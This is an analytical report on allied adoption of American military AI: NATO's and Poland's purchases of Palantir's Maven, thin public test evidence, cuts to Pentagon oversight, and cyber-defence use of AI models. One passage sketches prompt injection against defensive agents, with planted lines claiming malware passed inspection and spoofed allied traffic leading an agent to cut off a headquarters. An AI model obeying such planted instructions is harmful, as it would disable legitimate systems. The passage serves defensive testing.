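*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Some of those 2,000 were presumably checking each other's work. With fewer people to catch mistakes, the software has to make fewer mistakes or make them easier to spot for the results to be as reliable as before.

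### A purchase in six months

NATO's communications agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven system on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software was for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. NATO had outlined its needs only six months earlier, and DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* quotes it calling the contract one of the most expeditious in its history. Allied Command Operations planned to start using Maven within 30 days of the April announcement.

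NATO negotiated with Palantir alone, without a competition. According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a representative of NATO's military headquarters defended this by saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". "Proven" could mean that those nations had measured Maven's accuracy, or only that they had used it without a serious breakdown. But AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) cites a New York Times judgement that use in Ukraine had shown the Americans how limited the technology was.

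Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, about 21 months after NATO outlined the requirement. That is within the adoption plan's 24-month limit, but the plan cannot explain the speed, because allies endorsed the plan three months after the purchase.

NATO has disclosed little about how it tested the Maven Smart System. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and that NATO tested it "extensively" over the previous year, including in several exercises. The requirements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a standard for accuracy. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the centre, said that one exercise tested functions for automating the script and the opposing force's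 responses. Those functions help to run an exercise and have little to do with recognising targets such as tanks.

Exercises could produce much better evidence. The organisers know where every simulated enemy unit is, so they can count how many the software found, missed or falsely reported. NATO does not appear to have published any such count.

Maven was already in place at two NATO headquarters when Vice Admiral Morley said that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", according to Janes. Technicians can finish installing a system long before anyone learns where it fails, so declaring it technically complete is weak evidence that its users understand it.

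The software has also kept changing. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan quotes the American colonel who directs NATO's Maven task force as saying that NATO built and deployed more than 50 applications in Maven during 2025, or about one a week. The task force has eight people, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. It is unclear who tested the applications. Maven can also run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, and a good result with one model is little evidence of how another will perform.

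### Who bought it and who refused

European ministries face a choice between home-grown systems that may be less mature and a proven American one that leaves them dependent, as Reuters put it in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. They have chosen differently:

| State | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Poland | Signed a contract for Maven |
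| Britain | Has a three-year agreement with Palantir, signed in 2025 |
| Netherlands | Uses some Palantir software but wants a European alternative within two years |
| Germany | Has a shortlist of other suppliers and aims to deploy a system from 2027 |
| France | Is developing its own platform, Arcadia, and plans an operational version by mid-2027 |

Poland is the newest customer. In *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, Adamowski (2026) reported the contract on 30 November. In *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, Udinmwen (2026) put the contract's value at $300 million. It is unclear what tests Poland will run before its units use the software.

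Germany and France said they had not adopted Maven because they did not want to depend on an American company, at a time of frequent tension between President Trump and European leaders. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command also objected on grounds of secrecy, calling it "inconceivable" that employees of a private company should have access to the national military database. Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice president for Britain and Europe, replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

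The worry about dependence grew in October, when Ukraine lost the use of some American satellite terminals on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive. Mosley told Gray that Maven has no "kill switch" and that neither Palantir nor the US government can turn it off. He may be right, but a customer cut off from updates would be left with a working system whose classifiers gradually went out of date as the battlefield changed.

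None of these objections concerns accuracy, and Germany and France have not publicly cited poor test results as a reason for refusing Maven. Their refusal may leave them with less-tested software. A person familiar with Germany's shortlist told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year. Helsing unveiled its own product, Clarity, in November 2026 and said it could deliver an initial version to the Lithuania brigade within a few months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026).

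France plans to award at least some Arcadia contracts by the end of 2026, which would leave those suppliers about six months before the planned operational version. NATO took 15 months after signing to reach full capability with Maven, a product that many armies already used. The comparison is a little unfair, because an operational version is a lower bar than full capability and NATO planned to start using Maven within weeks. Still, fear of abandonment could lead an ally to rush testing so that it can do without its protector's system, a route that Snyder's theory doesn't make obvious.

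*France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration in July 2026 to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from Arcadia. Companies in both countries would benefit. Palantir also has sales to protect, so its chief executive, Alex Karp, was not neutral when he accused those responsible for Europe's innovation policy on 27 November of lacking either competence or the will to make hard decisions, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

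### Speed and oversight at the Pentagon

An ally that accepts American software with American test evidence depends on how well the Americans test. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. It set new development timelines and called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The strategy also requires models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, though this does not in itself reduce testing.

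Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than accepting imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. The argument has some force because adversaries are investing heavily in AI, as GAO itself points out. An army that takes hours to find a missile launcher may lose people to the launcher's fire in the meantime, and people make mistakes in the slower manual process too. Soldiers who use a system also find faults that laboratory tests would miss.

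But how much a country risks by waiting depends on its circumstances. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, while Poland was at peace. If Poland relies on American testing to adopt Maven, it also accepts Hegseth's judgement about how much risk is worth taking, which he made for different circumstances.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who check its systems. Its operational test office, DOT&E, oversees trials in which ordinary troops use new equipment in realistic conditions, and is independent of the officials who buy it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to a memo described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces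 more lethal, ready and efficient. Staffing has since partly recovered.

GAO's October report also found a weakness in the office that runs the department's "Responsible AI" programme, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that officials told GAO it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The working council that coordinates the programme did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were still incomplete in April 2026.

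The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. Andrew Mapes, the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, views the reorganisation more favourably. He told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had created an opportunity to move much more quickly.

The armed services run many of their own tests, so empty posts in a policy office do not prove that anyone skipped one. GAO's survey of ten AI projects is more relevant. Respondents for four projects said that no requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warns that the ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had reported.

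NATO bought Maven in March 2025, two months before the test office cuts and about ten months before the strategy, so neither affected the evidence NATO accepted for that purchase. Both came before Poland's contract, and both could affect later updates to NATO's version if NATO relies on American testing for them. It is unclear how much of Maven's testing went through either office.

### What a buyer cannot see

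Suppose Poland wants to know how well a classifier in Maven will find Russian missile launchers in a Polish forest. American test results would show which conditions had caused failures, so Polish testers could start with those. They could learn from a description of the training data whether it included images of snow, or images from the kind of drone Poland flies. They could also check that their own test images were not among the training images, because a model usually scores better on pictures it has seen before. With access to the model, engineers could search for small changes to an image that cause it to misclassify the image.

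Even American buyers don't always get this access. Air Force respondents told GAO that their industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or the models' characteristics. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, were not collecting lessons from AI purchases on contract terms such as data rights and testing. An ally with a smaller order will probably struggle to negotiate better terms, and the agencies have no collected lessons to share with it.

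An ally can still test the software from the outside by running it on footage the ally has already labelled and counting the mistakes. NATO is well placed to do this because it keeps its data on its own servers. But the test requires many labelled images of enemy equipment, which small states tend to lack, and testers have to repeat it after each significant update.

Identical software can also be more dangerous in one army than in another. An American unit might respond to a detection by sending a second drone for a closer look, while a smaller army with no drone to spare might have to decide from the first image. Even with the same classifier error rate, the smaller army would strike the wrong vehicle more often.

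Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, can create another problem. Suppose an ally's rules require two independent sources before a strike. Maven labels a vehicle as a launcher, and an analyst who has seen the label then reports a launcher. The file now contains two reports based on one observation. American tests would not reveal this problem if American rules did not require two independent sources. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, argue that commanders must combine enthusiasm for these tools with an understanding of the tools' limitations. Some of those limitations arise from the user's own procedures, as in this example.

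### When two allies' tools disagree

Allies that choose different software may send a commander different identifications of the same vehicle. Their models may have been trained on different images, or one may have used radar and the other video. Even when the models produce the same estimate, the tools may have different thresholds for reporting it. If one country's tool flags anything rated at least 50 per cent likely to be a launcher and another's requires 90 per cent, a vehicle that both rate at 70 per cent will appear on only one screen.

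An example with invented numbers shows what the commander would need to know. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a launcher. The American tool flags 90 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of other vehicles, and the ally's more cautious tool flags 60 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of other vehicles. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

| American tool | Ally's tool | Chance that the vehicle is a launcher |
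| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags it | Flags it | 94% |
| Flags it | Doesn't | 17% |
| Doesn't | Flags it | 29% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0.6% |

When only one tool flags a vehicle, a flag from the ally's tool is better evidence than one from the American tool, because the ally's tool raises so few false alarms. A commander might still trust the American tool more because it finds more launchers. Working out which flag is better evidence requires both tools' error rates, which allies tend to keep from each other.

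Agreement between the two tools can also mislead, because they may make the same mistakes if their models learned from similar images. If the American tool flags every vehicle that the ally's tool flags, the chance that a vehicle flagged by both is a launcher falls from 94 to 77 per cent, although the commander sees the same two flags.

CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, written around 2024, predicted that NATO would set the standards for interoperability and responsible use of military AI. NATO still lacks those standards for this problem. An official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) said that allies need to agree on how to train and document models, how to attribute their products, and how much confidence is enough to act on in a given situation. NATO's Maven complies with two existing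 standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, but those cover how systems attach security labels to data. The labels help control who may see a detection, but they don't show whether it is correct.

### What interoperability required

The capability gap is clearer here than in the drone cases. Some European government and military officials told Reuters that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale or operational experience. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said in September that allies were behind.

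Evidence of a demand from the alliance is harder to find. NATO bought Maven for its own headquarters and does not appear to have required members to buy it for theirs. American officers did have influence inside NATO. Two of them lead the Maven task force, and NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything that could combine such diverse data as flexibly. American commands were already heavy users of Maven when NATO bought it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). But an officer's recommendation of familiar software is different from an alliance deadline for its members. The Trump administration's demand that Europe take more responsibility for its own security gives allies at least as much reason to build their own systems.

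Germany and France could refuse because exchanging data requires common formats, and a state's own product can use them. The German armed forces and some parts of NATO already use SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic. But Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, said the open questions include whether all these platforms will work together and who will train the AI.

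No state has yet visibly lowered its own testing norm for this software. Poland signed its contract less than a week before this account ends, and Germany and France have not fielded their alternatives. NATO's headquarters has fielded Maven, but there is no published pass mark to compare its tests with. Until someone publishes test results, it is also impossible to tell whether an ally cut its own tests or inherited weak testing from the alliance's leader.

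The threat from Russia is enough to explain why Poland and NATO want such software. NATO is introducing Maven to monitor Russian forces on its eastern flank, according to RBC-Ukraine's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ*. Without the alliance, Poland would probably still have bought command software that uses AI, though perhaps from another company.

### Is the widely used system the safer choice?

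Palantir's main argument to Germany is that soldiers have already used Maven in combat. A small state that builds its own system has to find every broken data feed and confusing screen by itself. When an American corps reports a fault in Maven, Palantir can fix it for every customer. On this view, a weaker ally that accepts the leader's software may get a better-tested system than one that builds its own.

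The argument works best for faults that users can see and report, such as a frozen map. If the software misses a launcher under a camouflage net, the launcher never appears on the map and nobody may ever know. Soldiers in combat have no list of right answers to check against, so years of use can leave a long record of detections and hardly any record of what the software missed. The record also comes from the versions that soldiers used, so little of it applies to a new model.

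Wide use also carries a risk, because if every ally relies on the same classifier, an enemy who learns to fool it can fool them all. The allies would also have no second tool for checking its results.

The alternative to Maven is whatever else a ministry could field at about the same time, not a perfectly tested European system. There is probably better evidence that Maven can move data across networks and handle thousands of users than there will be for anything Germany or France has in 2027. The public evidence is too thin to favour either option for recognising targets through a particular army's sensors. Poland could get much of the missing evidence by running Maven on its own footage before giving it to units, but it is unclear whether the Polish contract allows the access and time to do this.

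## Cyber defence: Japan, NATO and access to American AI models

When allies share secrets, an intruder in one country's network can read what the others have sent. In cyber defence, the leading ally therefore has its own reason to ask for better security as well as more capability. Japan tightened its rules after the United States found Chinese hackers in Japan's defence networks, and there is no public sign that it rushed an untested tool into service. In 2026, European allies wanted American AI models to protect their networks, but for part of the year they could not get the best ones. There is no publicly known case of an ally responding by fielding a poorly tested substitute.

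### The intrusion into Japan's networks

In the autumn of 2020 the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, discovered that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks, according to The Washington Post's *China hacked Japan's sensitive defense networks, officials say* (2023). The hackers were after military plans, capabilities and assessments of Japan's weaknesses, according to a passage reproduced in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the head of the NSA and the deputy national security adviser flew to Tokyo to brief the defence minister, who asked them to alert the prime minister themselves. The hackers kept their access for about another year, according to The Japan Times (2023).

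This account comes from about a dozen unnamed current and former American and Japanese officials. Japan's chief spokesman said the government had not confirmed that any security information had leaked, according to SC Media's *Data breach from reported Chinese attack against Japan’s defense networks unconfirmed*, but that is not a denial that anyone got into the networks.

By 2023 Japan had strengthened its networks, but according to Arab News's summary of the report, US officials still thought them insecure enough to impede greater intelligence sharing between the Pentagon and the Japanese ministry. The day after the report appeared, the Pentagon said publicly that it was "confident" about sharing intelligence with Japan.

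The private warning to Japan was better evidence of an alliance demand than most of what NATO has published, because it concerned one weakness in one ally and came with a penalty. Japan stood to receive less intelligence, a mild form of the abandonment that Snyder described. But the warning had no deadline, and American officials contradicted it in public.

The Japanese case also differs from the example of the small ally whose protector could see only whether a drone was in service. The NSA had found the intruders itself, so Japan could not have satisfied Washington by buying something new while leaving its networks vulnerable.

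### What Japan changed

Japan's timetable for active cyber defence does not suggest haste. Parliament passed the active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025, more than four years after the NSA's discovery. The government planned to have the full system working by 2027, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

The law lets the government collect data about internet traffic crossing Japan's borders, such as the addresses of the computers involved and the pattern of their exchanges, but not the content of messages. If the data point to a foreign server that hackers are using to prepare an attack, the police or the armed forces can break into the server and disable it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. Companies must report attacks on their systems.

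An independent commission has to approve or review these actions. The government needs the commission's approval to take data from telecoms companies without their consent, according to *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* reports that a companion bill revised 18 existing laws, including those governing the police and the armed forces.

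The government probably needed strict oversight to pass the law at all, which explains the commission better than American concern does. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and a Communist lawmaker argued that the law violated this protection (Japan Press Weekly, *Cyber defense bill becomes law, allowing gov’t to collect information without consent*, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that Japan's intelligence and military services have historically kept to defensive roles, so new powers had to fit within constitutional limits.

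Security clearances, the background checks on people who handle secrets, are closer to what a worried ally would ask for. Japan already vetted people who handled defence and diplomatic secrets under a 2013 law. In May 2024 parliament extended clearances to sensitive economic information, including for company staff, effective a year later. But Japan had begun tightening its secrecy rules with the 2013 law, before the intrusion that the NSA found.

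None of these rules covers software testing. A clearance shows that a person can be trusted with a secret, and the commission decides whether an operation is lawful. Neither check would detect that a tool was about to disable the wrong server, which is a danger because hackers often work through hijacked computers belonging to hospitals or small businesses. It is unclear how Japan will test the tools it uses under the law, or how much AI they will contain.

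Japan is therefore evidence that pressure from an ally can raise one kind of assurance. American officials were asking for better protection of classified networks, which work as intended only if they keep intruders out. The Japanese reforms don't show whether an ally's concern would also lead to better testing of AI.

The threat of cyberattacks itself would have pushed Japan the same way. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada traces the law to a sharp rise in attacks, including a 2023 breach of the government's cybersecurity centre. In January 2025 Japanese police linked a hacking group called MirrorFace to dozens of attacks, and some of its bait emails used the phrase "Japan-U.S. alliance", according to ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data*.

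The Japanese government's chief spokesman, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said Japan aimed to "equal or exceed" the cyber capabilities of the United States and the major European countries, SecurityBrief reported. He also promised independent oversight. A government can therefore say openly that it wants to close a capability gap and still accept new checks on how it does so.

### How NATO uses AI to look for flaws

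NATO's cyber-defence spending has risen tenfold, according to an official cited in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026). Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said it had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає компанії OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). It is unclear how long the increase took or how much of the money goes to AI.

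Ellermann-Kingombe attributed the increase partly to threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. He said that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, and that AI could cut that to hours or even minutes. DiMolfetta and Konkel report that American and Canadian officials were already dealing with intrusions that involved AI.

NATO is using the same technology to find weaknesses in its own systems first. Its communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, and that Ukraine uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

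The 300 billion tokens in Zorz's title are a monthly maximum. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and the count covers both the models' input and their output. An AI system working through a program may read the same file dozens of times, so the figure reflects OpenAI's sales but is a poor measure of NATO's security.

Results from two other users are more informative. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the team that responds to attacks on EU institutions used several AI models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work, checked the findings on real systems, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

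The 95 per cent figure means the models raised few false alarms among the findings maintainers assessed. It doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that the reviewers examined source code rather than running applications, where a flaw may be harder to exploit or may appear only in combination with other software.

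An agency can start using a new AI model to search for flaws with much less test evidence than it would need for an agent, an AI system that takes actions on the network by itself. Somebody can check each finding before changing anything, so a model that is wrong half the time wastes engineers' hours but doesn't break anything.

NATO is also experimenting with agents. At Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026, participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped. An exercise is a good place to try newly built agents, but it is unclear whether NATO has since used any of them on a live network.

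### What an untested agent can break

The argument for agents is that they are fast. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a doctrine written by Estonian officials, company managers and academics, argue that defence at human pace is no longer enough because most countries face more attacks than they can handle. They base this on the threat, particularly Estonia's experience since the 2007 attack, and not on any request from an ally. They also insist that a defender's duty to be "lawful, reliable and right" has not changed.

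An agent can fail that duty by blocking legitimate traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence network handles a million connections a day, 100 of them hostile. The agent blocks 99 of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest. Even at that low error rate, about 1,000 of the 1,100 connections it blocks each day are legitimate, and one of them might be an ally's radar feed.

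Analysts could review each case before the agent acts. At five minutes each, 1,100 cases would take about 92 hours, or a full day's work for 12 people. A small state without 12 analysts to spare has to choose between an agent that is slow, one that does less, and one that acts unsupervised.

A defensive tool can also break the service it is protecting. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike had an automatic check for bad updates, but the check itself had a bug. Security software needs deep access to a computer, so its mistakes do more damage than those of an ordinary program. There was no attacker and the tool was not an AI agent, but an agent with the same access could cause damage in the same way.

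Intruders can also turn an agent against its owner. An agent built on a language model reads log files, emails and code, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, such as a line saying that a malicious program has already passed inspection. A cruder method is to send hostile traffic that appears to come from an allied headquarters. An agent working as designed may then cut off the headquarters.

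Replaying last month's traffic would give testers a fair estimate of false alarms, but that traffic contains no attempts to manipulate the agent. To test whether the agent can be manipulated, they need people who know how it works and are paid to defeat it. They also need a copy of the network that the agent can safely damage.

Restricting what the agent can do reduces how much evidence its owner needs before fielding it. An agency could let it isolate a single laptop for ten minutes but require a person's approval before it disconnects a server. A ministry in a hurry could then field an agent early and widen its powers as test results come in.

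### Who could use the strongest models

Allies' access to the most capable models depends on American companies and, since June 2026, visibly on the American government. Anthropic had limited a preview of its Mythos model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model found thousands of software flaws. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first, while EU institutions openly demanded access.

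On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) reports a reaction calling this a "wake-up call". *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, such as the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview, while ENISA lost its access.

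Access was also restored unevenly. Washington first cleared Mythos 5 for certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026), and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA did not get access until September, three months after the first selected partners. By then the talks had lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

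| Body | Reported access in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Britain | Among the first few countries to evaluate Mythos |
| ENISA | Cut off in June, received Mythos 5 by 10 September; had OpenAI's latest models before then |
| French, German and Polish cyber agencies | OpenAI's models by November; Mythos unclear |
| NATO's core institutions | OpenAI's models by November; Mythos unclear |

ENISA's alternative was another leading American model. An EU spokesman said the agency had already received OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This kept the agency's AI close to the state of the art but left it just as dependent on Washington. It is unclear what national agencies used during the 19-day withdrawal, or whether Japan had access to either model.

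ICDS describes a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models and for protecting them from Chinese influence. This suggests that Washington will keep treating access to these models as a security matter.

### Older models and untested ones

An ally that can't get a leading American model could use an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A defender using an open-weight model would probably miss some flaws that an attacker with a better model could find.

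That makes the older model less capable, but not less assured. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency has run an open-weight model on a copy of its network for six months and knows that it finds 60 of 100 planted flaws and wrongly blocks one connection in 10,000. A new American model finds 90 of the flaws, but nobody has measured how often it wrongly blocks connections. If the agency put the new model in charge of the network next week, it would gain capability and lose assurance.

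Open-weight models have some advantages for testing. The agency can keep the exact version it tested, on its own servers, and no supplier or government can change it or take it away. But attackers can download the same model and practise on it for as long as they like. The agency also has to trust that whoever trained the model didn't hide anything in it.

The danger is a sudden switch, because a new model needs new tests. An agency that loses its model overnight can turn the agent off and rely on people, keep it running with fewer powers, or switch to whatever other model is available. Only the last option would produce a less-assured system. The ally would then be filling a gap left by its protector, as in Latvia.

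No ally is known to have done this. That is only weak evidence that none has, because governments rarely reveal which software protects their networks, and an agency that made a rushed switch in June would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

### The four questions

| | Japan, 2020 to 2025 | European allies and NATO, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind its ally? | Yes, in network security | Yes, in AI models; less clearly in cyber defence as a whole |
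| Did an alliance demand shape the decision? | Probably for securing defence networks, less so for the 2025 law | Only in general terms |
| Testing below its own norm? | No sign; security rules became stricter | No sign |
| Same outcome without the alliance? | Much of it, perhaps later | Probably, though with different models |

NATO leaders have agreed to adopt advanced AI models, as Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, described in November, according to EconoTimes. This is the closest thing to a demand on the European side, but it is weak evidence because it applies to every member and doesn't appear to set a date. Estonia and Poland would want these tools anyway, because hostile neighbours have probed their networks for years.

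OpenAI's commercial interest also deserves some weight. The company published the token figure itself, in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, and a supplier to governments that spend freely gains from being seen inside NATO. In that announcement, Browne talked about understanding costs and comparing rival products before buying, as a careful customer would. He didn't mention a standard that the models had to meet.

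Allies that use American models also inherit whatever testing the supplier and the US government have done, as they do with Maven. Britain's early access let it make its own assessment, while most of Europe had to wait. Late access could encourage haste, since an agency that has waited months for a model and already lost access once may want to use it immediately. However, ENISA began by testing Mythos 5 when it received the model.
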